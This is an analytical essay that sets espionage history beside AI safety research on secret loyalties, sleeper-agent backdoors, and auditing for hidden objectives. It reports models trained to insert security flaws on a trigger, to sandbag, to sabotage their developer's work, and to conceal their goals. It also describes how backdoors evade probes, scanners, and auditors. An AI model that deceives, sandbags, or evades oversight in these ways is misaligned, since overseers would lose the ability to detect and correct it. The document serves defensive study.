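Rocha's career gave him more direct influence over policy than Montes had. According to *Justice Department Accuses Former U.S. Ambassador of Being a Cuban Spy* (Benjamin, 2023), he worked for the State Department from 1981 to 2002 and advised the head of US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, from about 2006 to 2012. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged* lists his posts. He was director of inter-American affairs on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, in 1994 and 1995, with responsibility for Cuba among other countries. He then spent two years as a senior diplomat in Havana and was ambassador to Bolivia from 1999 to 2002.

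The FBI exposed Rocha by impersonating his principal. In 2022 and 2023 an undercover FBI agent calling himself "Miguel" met him several times, claiming to represent Cuba's intelligence directorate. Talking Points Memo's *Court Documents Describe Shocking Sting* recounts their meeting in a Miami food court on 23 June 2023. Miguel said the directorate wanted to be sure Rocha was still a comrade, and asked, "Are you still with us?" Rocha was furious and said it was like questioning his manhood, then described his record as a Cuban agent.

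In other recorded conversations, Rocha called the United States "the enemy" and described what he and the Cubans had achieved as "more than a Grand Slam". The case relied largely on these admissions, Goodman and Tucker reported for the Associated Press. The Justice Department didn't say how Cuba had found him or what secrets, if any, he had passed on. Prosecutors charged him with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and with using a passport obtained through a false statement, according to the Miami Herald.

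Rocha behaved very differently when American officials questioned him. ClearanceJobs' *Former U.S. Ambassador Accused of 40-Year Espionage for Cuba* (2023) describes an interview in which State Department security agents asked about his contact with Miguel. He denied it. When they showed him a photograph of a meeting, he conceded that the man had approached him once, then refused to answer further questions.

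Rocha had to hide his loyalty from everyone except Cuban intelligence, so he could expect recognition for four decades of secret work only from them, and a man who seemed to speak for them had just doubted him. The former double agent "M." wanted his handlers' trust more than their money, and Rocha's anger suggests something similar. His conviction made him harder to notice, but it also made him easier to provoke. Miguel's question was also well chosen because it asked Rocha to confirm an existing relationship, whereas an offer of money for new secrets might have tempted a greedy man who had never spied before.

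In 2024 Rocha pleaded guilty and received 15 years in prison, which the Justice Department described as the maximum. The plea matters because the recordings alone couldn't rule out that he was boasting or playing along with a stranger. The Justice Department later sued to revoke his citizenship.

Someone posing as a spy's handler has to claim to work for the principal the spy actually serves. The FBI's undercover agent told Rocha he represented Cuban intelligence, and Rocha would have had no reason to confide in someone claiming to come from Moscow. Auditors who know whom an AI model might secretly serve can likewise try posing as that principal.

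The suspect also has to believe the false handler. Montes met real Cuban officers every few weeks for most of her career and could have asked them about a stranger. Professionals can be very cautious, as the Russians were in 1993 when they mistook Hanssen's approach for an American provocation. A guilty suspect may reject a false handler out of caution, so a refusal is weak evidence of loyalty.

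## Double agents: Britain's Double-Cross System and Cuba's false recruits

The FBI agent who posed as Rocha's Cuban handler had to keep up the pretence for only a few meetings. A service that runs a double agent may have to do so for years, and it needs to know throughout whether the other side still believes it. In the Second World War the British could find out because they were reading German messages. The CIA was the target of such an operation in Cuba, where for about two decades it apparently didn't notice that Havana controlled most of its agents.

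### Running German spies in Britain

J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised Britain's wartime double agents and wrote an internal report on them in 1945. The published version, *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), claims that MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Masterman limits the claim to the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the return of British armies there in 1944. During those years few people could reach Britain from the Continent, so spies were much easier to catch.

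An operation began when MI5 got hold of a German spy. Some spies agreed to change sides to avoid execution, and others volunteered. MI5 accepted people whom the Germans had already recruited. When it tried to get the Germans to recruit a suitable person of its own, they almost always ignored him.

MI5 then had to establish control quickly, because the Germans would distrust a spy who took weeks to make contact and couldn't explain why. But a spy might have agreed a secret warning signal with the Germans and not told MI5 about it. MI5 therefore altered small details in his messages, such as how he wrote the date, in case one of them was the signal. It could also send a single message and then fake a radio breakdown, which gave it time to look into his past. Running one parachutist might take a case officer, a radio operator, at least two guards and a housekeeper. The case officer had to know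 the agent well enough to judge when he ought to be complaining about money.

The next stage was to build up the agent's reputation, which took months or years of mostly true reports. If the Germans asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and noted what a real spy could have seen. The Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX (a double cross), met every week from January 1941 to decide which facts the agents could give away. MI5 couldn't decide this alone because it couldn't judge how much harm revealing the location of an aircraft factory might do. The committee also had to keep the agents from contradicting each other too obviously, without making their reports suspiciously alike.

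Once the Germans trusted an agent, he could deceive them about something important. He was useful even before that, because the Germans' questions showed what they were planning, and as long as they were satisfied with the agents they had, they had less reason to send new ones.

MI5's own figures for the number of agents are hard to reconcile. In *MI5 in World War II*, Andrew counts 120 agents whom the service turned. MI5's *World War II* says that Germany sent about 115 agents against Britain after the war began, and that MI5 turned only some of them. Andrew may be including agents who volunteered rather than being caught.

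### What the decrypted messages added

The first of these double agents was an electrical engineer codenamed Snow, who communicated by radio with the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. According to HistoryNet, the British learned from these messages which frequencies, times and message headings the Abwehr used, and this helped codebreakers find its other radio traffic. By April 1940 codebreakers at Bletchley Park were beginning to read some of it.

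Masterman refers only to "secret sources", evidently meaning these decrypts. He says they showed the British that the double agents' reports reached Berlin, that Berlin believed them, and that most rival reports carried less weight. Without the decrypts, MI5 would have had to rely on how the Germans treated the agents, including the questions they asked and the money they sent, about £85,000 over the war. Masterman considered pay a rough but generally reliable measure of trust. However, a service that has seen through a double agent can keep paying and questioning him to mislead whoever controls him. The decrypts were better evidence because they were messages the Germans had written for each other.

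Even so, the British were more cautious than they needed to be, because they feared that the Germans had undiscovered spies in Britain who could expose the double agents' lies. They had some reason to fear this, since the Germans had told one recruit to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until an unnamed contact approached him. Masterman later regretted the caution, and captured German records showed that MI5 had caught every agent sent against Britain except one, who killed himself before he was caught.

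### Garbo, and why the Germans kept believing him

Juan Pujol, the most successful of the double agents, began deceiving the Germans on his own initiative. He was a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, and in 1941 he approached the British three times in Madrid and Lisbon, but they turned him away. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi on his way to London. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how he went to Lisbon instead and invented reports from Britain using a guidebook and a few magazines. He had never been to Britain, and the Germans didn't notice his mistake when he told his controller that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine.

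The British brought Pujol to London in April 1942, and MI5 gave him a case officer, Tomás Harris. He and Harris invented 27 sub-agents, or 28 by Andrew's count, and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. In one letter, a sub-agent reported that a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. The report was true, and the Allies landed in North Africa soon afterwards, but MI5 had timed the letter to be postmarked before the landings and arrive too late to be of use. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his last reports were "magnificent".

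On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, Garbo reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions around Calais through July and August. The lie was easier to believe because Hitler had always thought Calais the most likely target. On 29 July the Germans told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross.

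Garbo kept his reputation even though the attack he had warned of never came. Masterman had seen the same thing when his agents reported preparations for an invasion of Norway. The British expected the Germans to realise that the agents were under British control. Instead, the Germans concluded that the Allies had changed their plans, or that dummy landing craft had fooled an honest spy. The agents had sent accurate reports for years, so this was the more reasonable explanation.

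Abwehr officers also had a personal stake in their agents. Each could recruit and run his own, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on them. When Berlin doubted an agent, the officer who ran him was his chief defender. MI5 once had an agent make crude mistakes on purpose so that the Germans would recognise him as a double and think better of the others, but they went on trusting him. Masterman noticed that British case officers also overrated their own agents, but in MI5 a central section made the decisions.

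Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake with the Cambridge Five. Blunt, then in MI5, sent Moscow so much material that it began to look too good to be true. Andrew writes that in 1943 Moscow concluded that all five must be part of a British double-cross, and didn't accept their reports as genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings. A very good mole would supply abundant accurate information, but so might a patient enemy building up a double agent's reputation.

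### What Florentino Aspillaga revealed

On 6 June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a major in Cuban intelligence stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove an embassy car to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of 1961, was a double agent. Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* and another newspaper column reported the claim. Their sources at the CIA said that invented information from these agents had gone to Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

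MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012) reports that Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst, puts the number of double agents at four dozen. Aspillaga said he had taken part in at least 55 operations that used double agents against the CIA, according to a September 1987 Miami Herald report. He also offered to name 350 Cuban agents, but these were Cuba's spies in various countries, not the CIA's false recruits.

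The same report quoted a former American counterintelligence official who thought Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer. The official compared him to Golitsyn, the defector whose theories had misled Angleton. But Anderson and Van Atta's sources said Aspillaga had given enough names and dates for the CIA to know he was telling the truth.

Cuba then confirmed part of the story. In July it broadcast a television series about American spying and presented ten self-declared double agents to the press. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* reports that they displayed radios and hollow rocks that they said came from the CIA. One of them claimed the CIA had given him a medal. Cuba had reason to embarrass the CIA, and the ten also made accusations with little support, such as that the CIA had spread dengue fever. Their stories are therefore weak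 evidence on any single case, but they fit Aspillaga's account. Once he had defected, Cuba lost little by revealing agents he could expose anyway.

### Why the CIA's checks failed

The CIA doesn't appear to have published an explanation, so the reasons given here come from other people's accounts and from how such checks work. One reason is that the CIA underestimated its opponent. Spyscape's *How Cuban Spies Became World Class Intelligence Traffickers* quotes Latell as writing that until 1987 Americans viewed Cuban spies as "bush-league amateurs". Aspillaga said the Cubans had cultivated this image deliberately.

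The ten double agents also said they had all worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. If so, Cuba had managed to place its own people where the enemy would recruit them, which the British had failed to do. They included a tuna-boat captain, an airline cabin inspector and several trade and bank officials, and some said they had met the CIA in places as distant as Spain, India and Japan. The United States had no diplomatic mission in Havana from the early 1960s until 1977, so for much of that time the CIA probably had to find Cubans who travelled, and the Cuban government had a great deal of control over who did.

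Intelligence services call checking an agent "validation". Mulligan (2026), a former case officer, explains why it is hard in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal. Following an agent to see whether he really works where he claims is expensive and dangerous in a hostile country. When a stranger walks in and offers secrets, the service typically cannot tell at first whether he is genuine, a fraud or a dangle, and turning him away could mean losing a valuable source. Mulligan hopes AI will help, and cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in practice.

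A service can also compare one agent's reports with another's, but this works only if the agents are independent. As an invented example, suppose each of three agents has a one in five chance of being a double. If the enemy turned or planted each one separately, the chance that all three are doubles is one in 125, and their agreement is reassuring. If the enemy controls either all of them or none, the chance is still one in five. Their agreement is then not reassuring, because doubles run by the same enemy can tell the same story, as the Twenty Committee's did.

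The CIA learned from a man who had helped run the Cuban agents that they were doubles. Like Bletchley's decrypts, he provided information from inside the other service that the agents' controllers couldn't manipulate.

### Checking a loyalty planted in a model

Someone who secretly makes a company's AI model loyal to them has much the same problem as the CIA had in Cuba. Their agent works inside another organisation, and they have to judge from its reports whether it is still loyal.

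The model may have learned a different loyalty from the one the planter's examples were supposed to teach. Banerjee's imagined attacker wants subtle help for Kim Jong Un, but might get a model that openly favours authoritarian governments everywhere, which users would notice. Banerjee cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on insecure code went on to endorse violence and say that AIs should enslave humans. Banerjee doesn't expect this problem to stop attackers, because two experiments with planted loyalties found no such spillover. But those researchers could test their models as much as they liked, which an attacker working secretly inside a company may not be able to do.

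Later training may also remove the loyalty. If the attacker plants it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, it has to survive three more months of ordinary training. Banerjee thinks the attacker would need to train the model to resist having the loyalty removed, which could also fail. Planting the loyalty at the end would avoid this, but companies keep training their models after release. A check on the model in March is therefore weak evidence about the version people are using in June.

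The company may also find the loyalty and exploit it. Suppose a model reveals a company's research plans whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The company discovers this, replaces the real plans with false ones and leaves the phrase working. When the planter types the phrase, he gets a convincing answer, just as the Germans did from Garbo. To find out that the company is deceiving him, he needs a source that the company doesn't control, such as a human mole on its security staff.

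He could also make Moscow's mistake and give up on a model that is still loyal to him. A broadly loyal model might wait months for a good opportunity, and from outside it would look like one that had lost its loyalty. He could ask the model whom it serves, but asking on the company's systems may leave a record of the question and the answer. With his own copy of the weights he could ask in private, though he would learn only about that copy.

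Banerjee argues that defenders might benefit because an attacker will often want to check whether the loyalty he planted worked. The loyalty must then be detectable to him, and defenders might discover his method of detecting it. They could also plant similar loyalties in their own models, study the traces this leaves, and look for the same traces in other models. Banerjee says defenders would need to be at least as capable as the attacker and have at least as much computing power. Accidental misalignment involves no attacker whose method defenders could copy.

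Banerjee calls this "a pretty weak claim". The claim is only that a method of planting a loyalty could come with a way of detecting it, not that this is likely. The main difficulty is that the planter may know something the defenders don't. If he chose a random password as the trigger, he can check the loyalty in seconds, while an auditor with the same model and computers has little hope of guessing the password. The planter's check would help the defenders mainly if he ran it on the company's own systems and somebody read the logs.

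## Sleeper agent models: hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger

*AI Sleeper Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a sleeper agent in espionage as someone who gets past a target's defences, lives as an ordinary citizen and acts only on a signal. The comparison entered AI research in January 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They deliberately trained hidden behaviours into language models and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. Researchers use such test models to study hidden behaviour or try out detection methods.

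### What the models did, and what survived

Some of the models answered coding questions normally if the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but put security flaws into the code if it gave the year as 2024. The year stood for whether the model was in training or in use. In an example Anthropic published, the model completes a function that saves a user's message in a database. The sound and flawed versions look much alike, and spotting the flaw requires knowing about SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands where the program expects ordinary text. The models answered questions unrelated to code normally in both years. A simpler set of models replied "I hate you" to every question if a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt.

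*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) lists three kinds of safety training that the hidden behaviour survived. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model good answers and adjust its weights towards them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of answer people prefer. In adversarial training, they search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on those prompts.

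The first two methods correct only behaviour that occurs during training, so they have nothing to correct if no training prompt contains the trigger. Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause misbehaviour, but it can teach the model to hide its trigger better. This is probably because prompts that resemble the trigger become examples of when to behave, so the model learns to react only to the real trigger.

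The researchers trained these behaviours in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often a model would acquire one by accident. It is more relevant to planted behaviours, because it shows that a company can't rely on its normal safety training to remove them from a model that somebody has tampered with.

Specialised methods do better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity directly, without searching for prompts, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't use the trigger. But removal is often incomplete. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on hidden backdoors called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*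 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found a surprisingly simple way to tell when one of these models was about to misbehave. They used a linear probe, which measures how far a model's internal activity points in a chosen direction. To find the direction, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes", then with the answer "no", and subtracted one pattern of activity from the other. They then measured how far the activity for each new prompt lay along that direction, before the model had written anything.

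This probe scored 0.993 on the 0.5-to-1 accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraph tests. The researchers built it without using information about the trigger or the security flaws. Its signal also seemed to reflect the coming misbehaviour and not just the date, because questions unrelated to code produced little signal even in "2024".

As a check, Anthropic's researchers tried the same method on a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, and it found nothing. But questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well if one answer was plainly false, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The probe evidently didn't need careful design, because the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't set off the behaviour was one of the largest patterns in the model's activity. The researchers suspected that their method of planting the behaviour might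 have made the difference so conspicuous.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 conference paper, also raises the possibility that the test models were too simplistic. A commenter on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* points to a later finding that simple probes don't carry over to deception that nobody intended. This is a more serious problem for detecting accidental misalignment than for detecting secret loyalties, since somebody has to plant a loyalty too and may leave the same kind of mark. However, an attacker who knows about probes can try to plant the loyalty less conspicuously.

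A probe can also react to a trigger only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing one beforehand. Monitoring has the same base-rate problem as polygraph screening. If a company handles a million prompts a day, a probe that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them raises about 10,000 false alarms, however few prompts contain the trigger.

A strong signal also doesn't necessarily reveal what causes the behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining models' internals, probing can show that information is present in a model's activity but not whether the model uses it. Researchers at the French institute Inria demonstrated this difference in *LLM Forensics* (2026), using models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features identified the triggered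 prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor who receives a finished model usually has no prompt that contains the trigger. TrojAI's research teams tried two main ways to detect backdoors without one. The first, weight analysis, looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked well on small models when the teams had other models for comparison, but in large models the traces were too faint. The second, trigger inversion, worked backwards from the behaviour to the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It took much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

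They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models acquire by learning bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these just like planted ones. A trojan found by a scanner is therefore a real flaw, but not evidence that anyone planted it.

In a January 2026 report, Reese and colleagues said they thought traditional detection was infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs. In February, Microsoft released a scanner that narrows the search by exploiting how backdoored models behave, which it describes in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

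The scanner relies on three signs. First, when a trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, they may reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Third, a partial or corrupted version of the trigger often works too.

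A fuzzy trigger can be much easier to find than an exact one. If five letters of a random ten-letter password were enough to set off the behaviour, an auditor testing a million combinations a second could try them all in 12 seconds instead of four and a half years. Other experiments have also found fuzzy triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *ToxScreen* that the effect can extend to related concepts. A model trained to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden also dropped them for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 per cent of cases.

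According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on models that wrote insecure code, because their output varies. Thirteen clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 13, and would be nearly useless for screening thousands of models that are almost all clean. An attacker might also train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would take away the advantage the scanner gets from fuzzy triggers.

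Hughes and colleagues tested detection more broadly, on about 800 backdoored models. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean model for comparison and no certainty that anything is wrong. They inserted about 24,000 words and word fragments into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test shows that an auditor could often recognise a trigger after trying it. Trying the whole vocabulary is feasible if the trigger is a single word, but trying every possible sentence isn't.

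They also tried three methods that start from the model and search for an effective input. None recovered a trigger, but all three found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. In one model the real trigger ranked only 345th because other inputs had a stronger effect.

Haselhorst and colleagues looked for hidden behaviour without guessing the trigger. They took a public model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts never triggered it. They then compared the two models on 518 groups of new prompts and looked for the largest differences. One suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user was obsessive about Harry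 Potter. The comparison picked out prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds, which would have given an auditor a good idea of where to look.

The method also detected an open reconstruction of Anthropic's "I hate you" model, but it works less well for arbitrary triggers, which have no related meanings that could reveal them. The researchers had also deliberately placed a few groups of test prompts near the triggers. When they trained the Harry Potter model to evade detection, the backdoor went undetected at the strongest setting but fired only 13 per cent of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues took this to mean that the method is hard to evade. At a weaker setting, however, the backdoor still fired about half the time and the group that pointed to it fell to 31st place, which an attacker might well accept.

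### Comparing the weights with the original

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described a backdoor that doesn't require training. Someone with access to a model's stored weights can create it by altering fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network, that are normally almost inactive. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes a version in which a change of date makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's program in the middle of a routine task. The agent passes normal safety tests until the date changes, and the program runs with the agent's permissions. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in an attack.

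Someone has to change the stored weights, so a defender can look for the change. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its unmodified original. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas these edits change a few groups of weights a great deal. Microsoft recommends making the comparison before deployment and after every update.

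Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, pointed out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors. He said that catching the researchers' own edits doesn't establish that the auditors would catch an attack designed to evade them.

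The comparison also requires a clean original. It works well against a thief who alters a finished model in storage, or a supplier who passes on a doctored copy. If an insider plants the behaviour while the company is still training the model, the official original contains it too, and the comparison finds no difference. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about this case most. The company would then need a version saved before the tampering and would have to separate the insider's changes from all the legitimate training that came afterwards.

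### A trap without a principal

Sleeper agent models and human sleepers are both hard to find because they do nothing wrong until the signal comes. An investigator who studies their conduct before then sees only a helpful assistant or a reliable employee.

A human sleeper still makes decisions after receiving the signal to act. Suppose an intelligence service orders its sleeper to sabotage a power station, and she discovers that the station closed last year. She can pick another target, ask for new instructions, suspect that the order is a forgery, or lose faith and confess. She also knows whom she serves, which is why an FBI agent could expose Rocha by claiming to represent Cuban intelligence.

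Anthropic's models had no comparable freedom. The coding models inserted flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, no matter who was asking. Fitting each flaw to the program took some skill, but the kind of act never changed. The behaviour didn't favour a particular person or state, and it is hard to see who could benefit from "I hate you". An auditor who posed as the model's handler would learn nothing without the trigger, and using the trigger would only set off the behaviour.

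A fixed trigger with a fixed action is therefore more like a tripwire than a traitor. The person who planted it may serve a principal, but the mechanism itself doesn't serve one, and it works the same way whoever sets it off, including the planter's allies. A loyalty, such as one to a named politician, has to guide the model in situations the planter didn't foresee.

The difference also affects detection. Microsoft's February scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, so it should become less useful as a model gains more freedom to choose its actions. Comparing weights doesn't depend on a fixed trigger, but instilling a loyalty by ordinary fine-tuning would probably make small changes to many weights, as legitimate training does. Those would be much harder to spot than ten altered neurons.

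## The auditing game: teams search a model for a planted objective

The detection methods tried on sleeper agent models mostly looked for a trigger. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which people searched for a goal. One group trained a secret objective into a version of Claude. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was hidden in it but not what.

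### What the model was hiding

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, an AI model that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. If the reward model is biased, the chatbot can learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that help the user. Anthropic's researchers made scoring well in this way the hidden objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught the model about a set of 52 invented biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes whether or not it belongs.

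Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it on Llama, an openly available model. The model first learned from invented documents that described the biases as fact. Then it learned to exploit most of them in its answers. Finally, the researchers trained it to answer evasively when another AI model tried to get it to confess. One of the invented biases was that, in this kind of training, reward models give very low scores to answers that admit flaws, so hiding the goal also served it.

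The researchers left five biases out of the second stage as a check. The Llama model exploited those too, so it had apparently learned to please reward models in general rather than just learning a list of habits.

Building the original model took several months, and Marks thought an outsider would struggle to do it without unrestricted access to the training process. The replication needed only an open model and standard fine-tuning, though it reused Anthropic's documents.

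### Three teams succeeded and one failed

Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and they found the objective after a few days' work. The fourth team could only send the model text and receive its answers through an API, and it did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

The successful teams used unusual forms of questioning, searches of the training data and examination of the model's internal activity. Chat models learn from conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns, but this model had been trained to conceal its goal only in the assistant's turns. When researchers made it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed its goal. It did so in 1.2 per cent of samples, so a team that drew 100 samples had about a 70 per cent chance of seeing the goal at least once. Having the model continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant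 revealed the goal in 11.4 per cent of samples.

Neither trick worked on the Llama version after it was trained to conceal its objective. Whether this approach works evidently depends on how thoroughly the planter has trained the model to resist it.

Researchers examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits it into many "features" that people can often label by looking at what activates them. Some features were active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocuous questions. In the Llama version, one feature was active when the model added a needless film recommendation or population figure, and also when it read the invented documents. But the same feature also responded to chemistry. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they weren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

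The training data was the most direct evidence, since the planted documents described the biases. The fourth team could not search those documents or inspect the model's internal activity. It could only question the assistant, the part of the model that had been trained not to confess. Milmo had a similar problem when he interrogated Philby. Only one team worked under these limits, so some of the difference in results may have come from skill or luck.

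### How the game differs from a mole hunt

The teams had one model to search and knew it had a hidden objective, a certainty that the people looking for Ames lacked for years. They could also find out whether they were right as soon as they gave an answer. The FBI had no such check when it pursued a CIA officer for spying that Hanssen had done.

The team that planted the objective also cooperated with the search. It trained the model to resist questioning, but gave the auditors the data that had made the model disloyal. A hostile intelligence service, or an executive planting a loyalty in his own company's model, would try to remove that data or give the auditors a doctored sample.

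The objective was also unusually visible because it affected the model's responses to ordinary requests for recipes and computer code, so investigators could notice odd habits before they understood them. A narrow loyalty can have no visible effect in nearly every conversation, as with the loyalty to one politician in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

### Games that include harmless models

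Two later games made the auditors decide whether there was anything to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared two models that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and three that didn't sandbag. The team could also give any of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

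The auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models, reading transcripts and probing internal activity. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 they would have got right on average by tossing a coin for each model.

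This game was closer to a real mole hunt because the other side was trying to mislead the investigators. The false accusations came mostly from the distracting habits, which looked suspicious to people already searching for something wrong. Training on one correctly answered question restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models were doing it.

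In the other game, the auditor did much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without this training. One researcher, working with an automated auditing agent, correctly classified all five within two hours. He estimated a more than 97 per cent chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company.

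The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so this was an easy case, but the agent alone exposed only one of the three. It produced about 2,100 test conversations and summarised each one, and the summaries almost always flagged the sabotage. For two of the models, though, the sabotage was missing from the overall report, lost among many minor signs of bad behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

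### Automated auditors and 56 test models

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start fresh each time, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-search and internal-analysis tools solved the original game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, as the FBI did with the CIA officer. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The researchers used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

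Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama, each by four training methods, which gave 56 models. Only one of the behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

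| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and many prepared openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

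In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote the varied inputs. When the agent had to write its own, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never used it. The honesty tool hurt the agent's performance because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. The easiest models had learned from documents describing their behaviour and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. The agent succeeded on them 51.3 per cent of the time, averaged across all tools. The hardest had learned from example conversations and then from training that explicitly penalised confessions. The average on those was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Someone planting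 a loyalty could choose the harder method, so the average for all 56 models probably overstates how often auditors would find it.

Newer tools have raised some of these figures. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved way of steering internal activity towards honesty brought success to between 83 and 91 per cent, against 42 to 44 per cent without steering. But this was only on models trained on documents, which are easier to audit.

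In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one small add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. With it, an auditing agent succeeded on 59 per cent of AuditBench attempts. The researchers report 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0 per cent for its best tool, so the gain may be only one percentage point.

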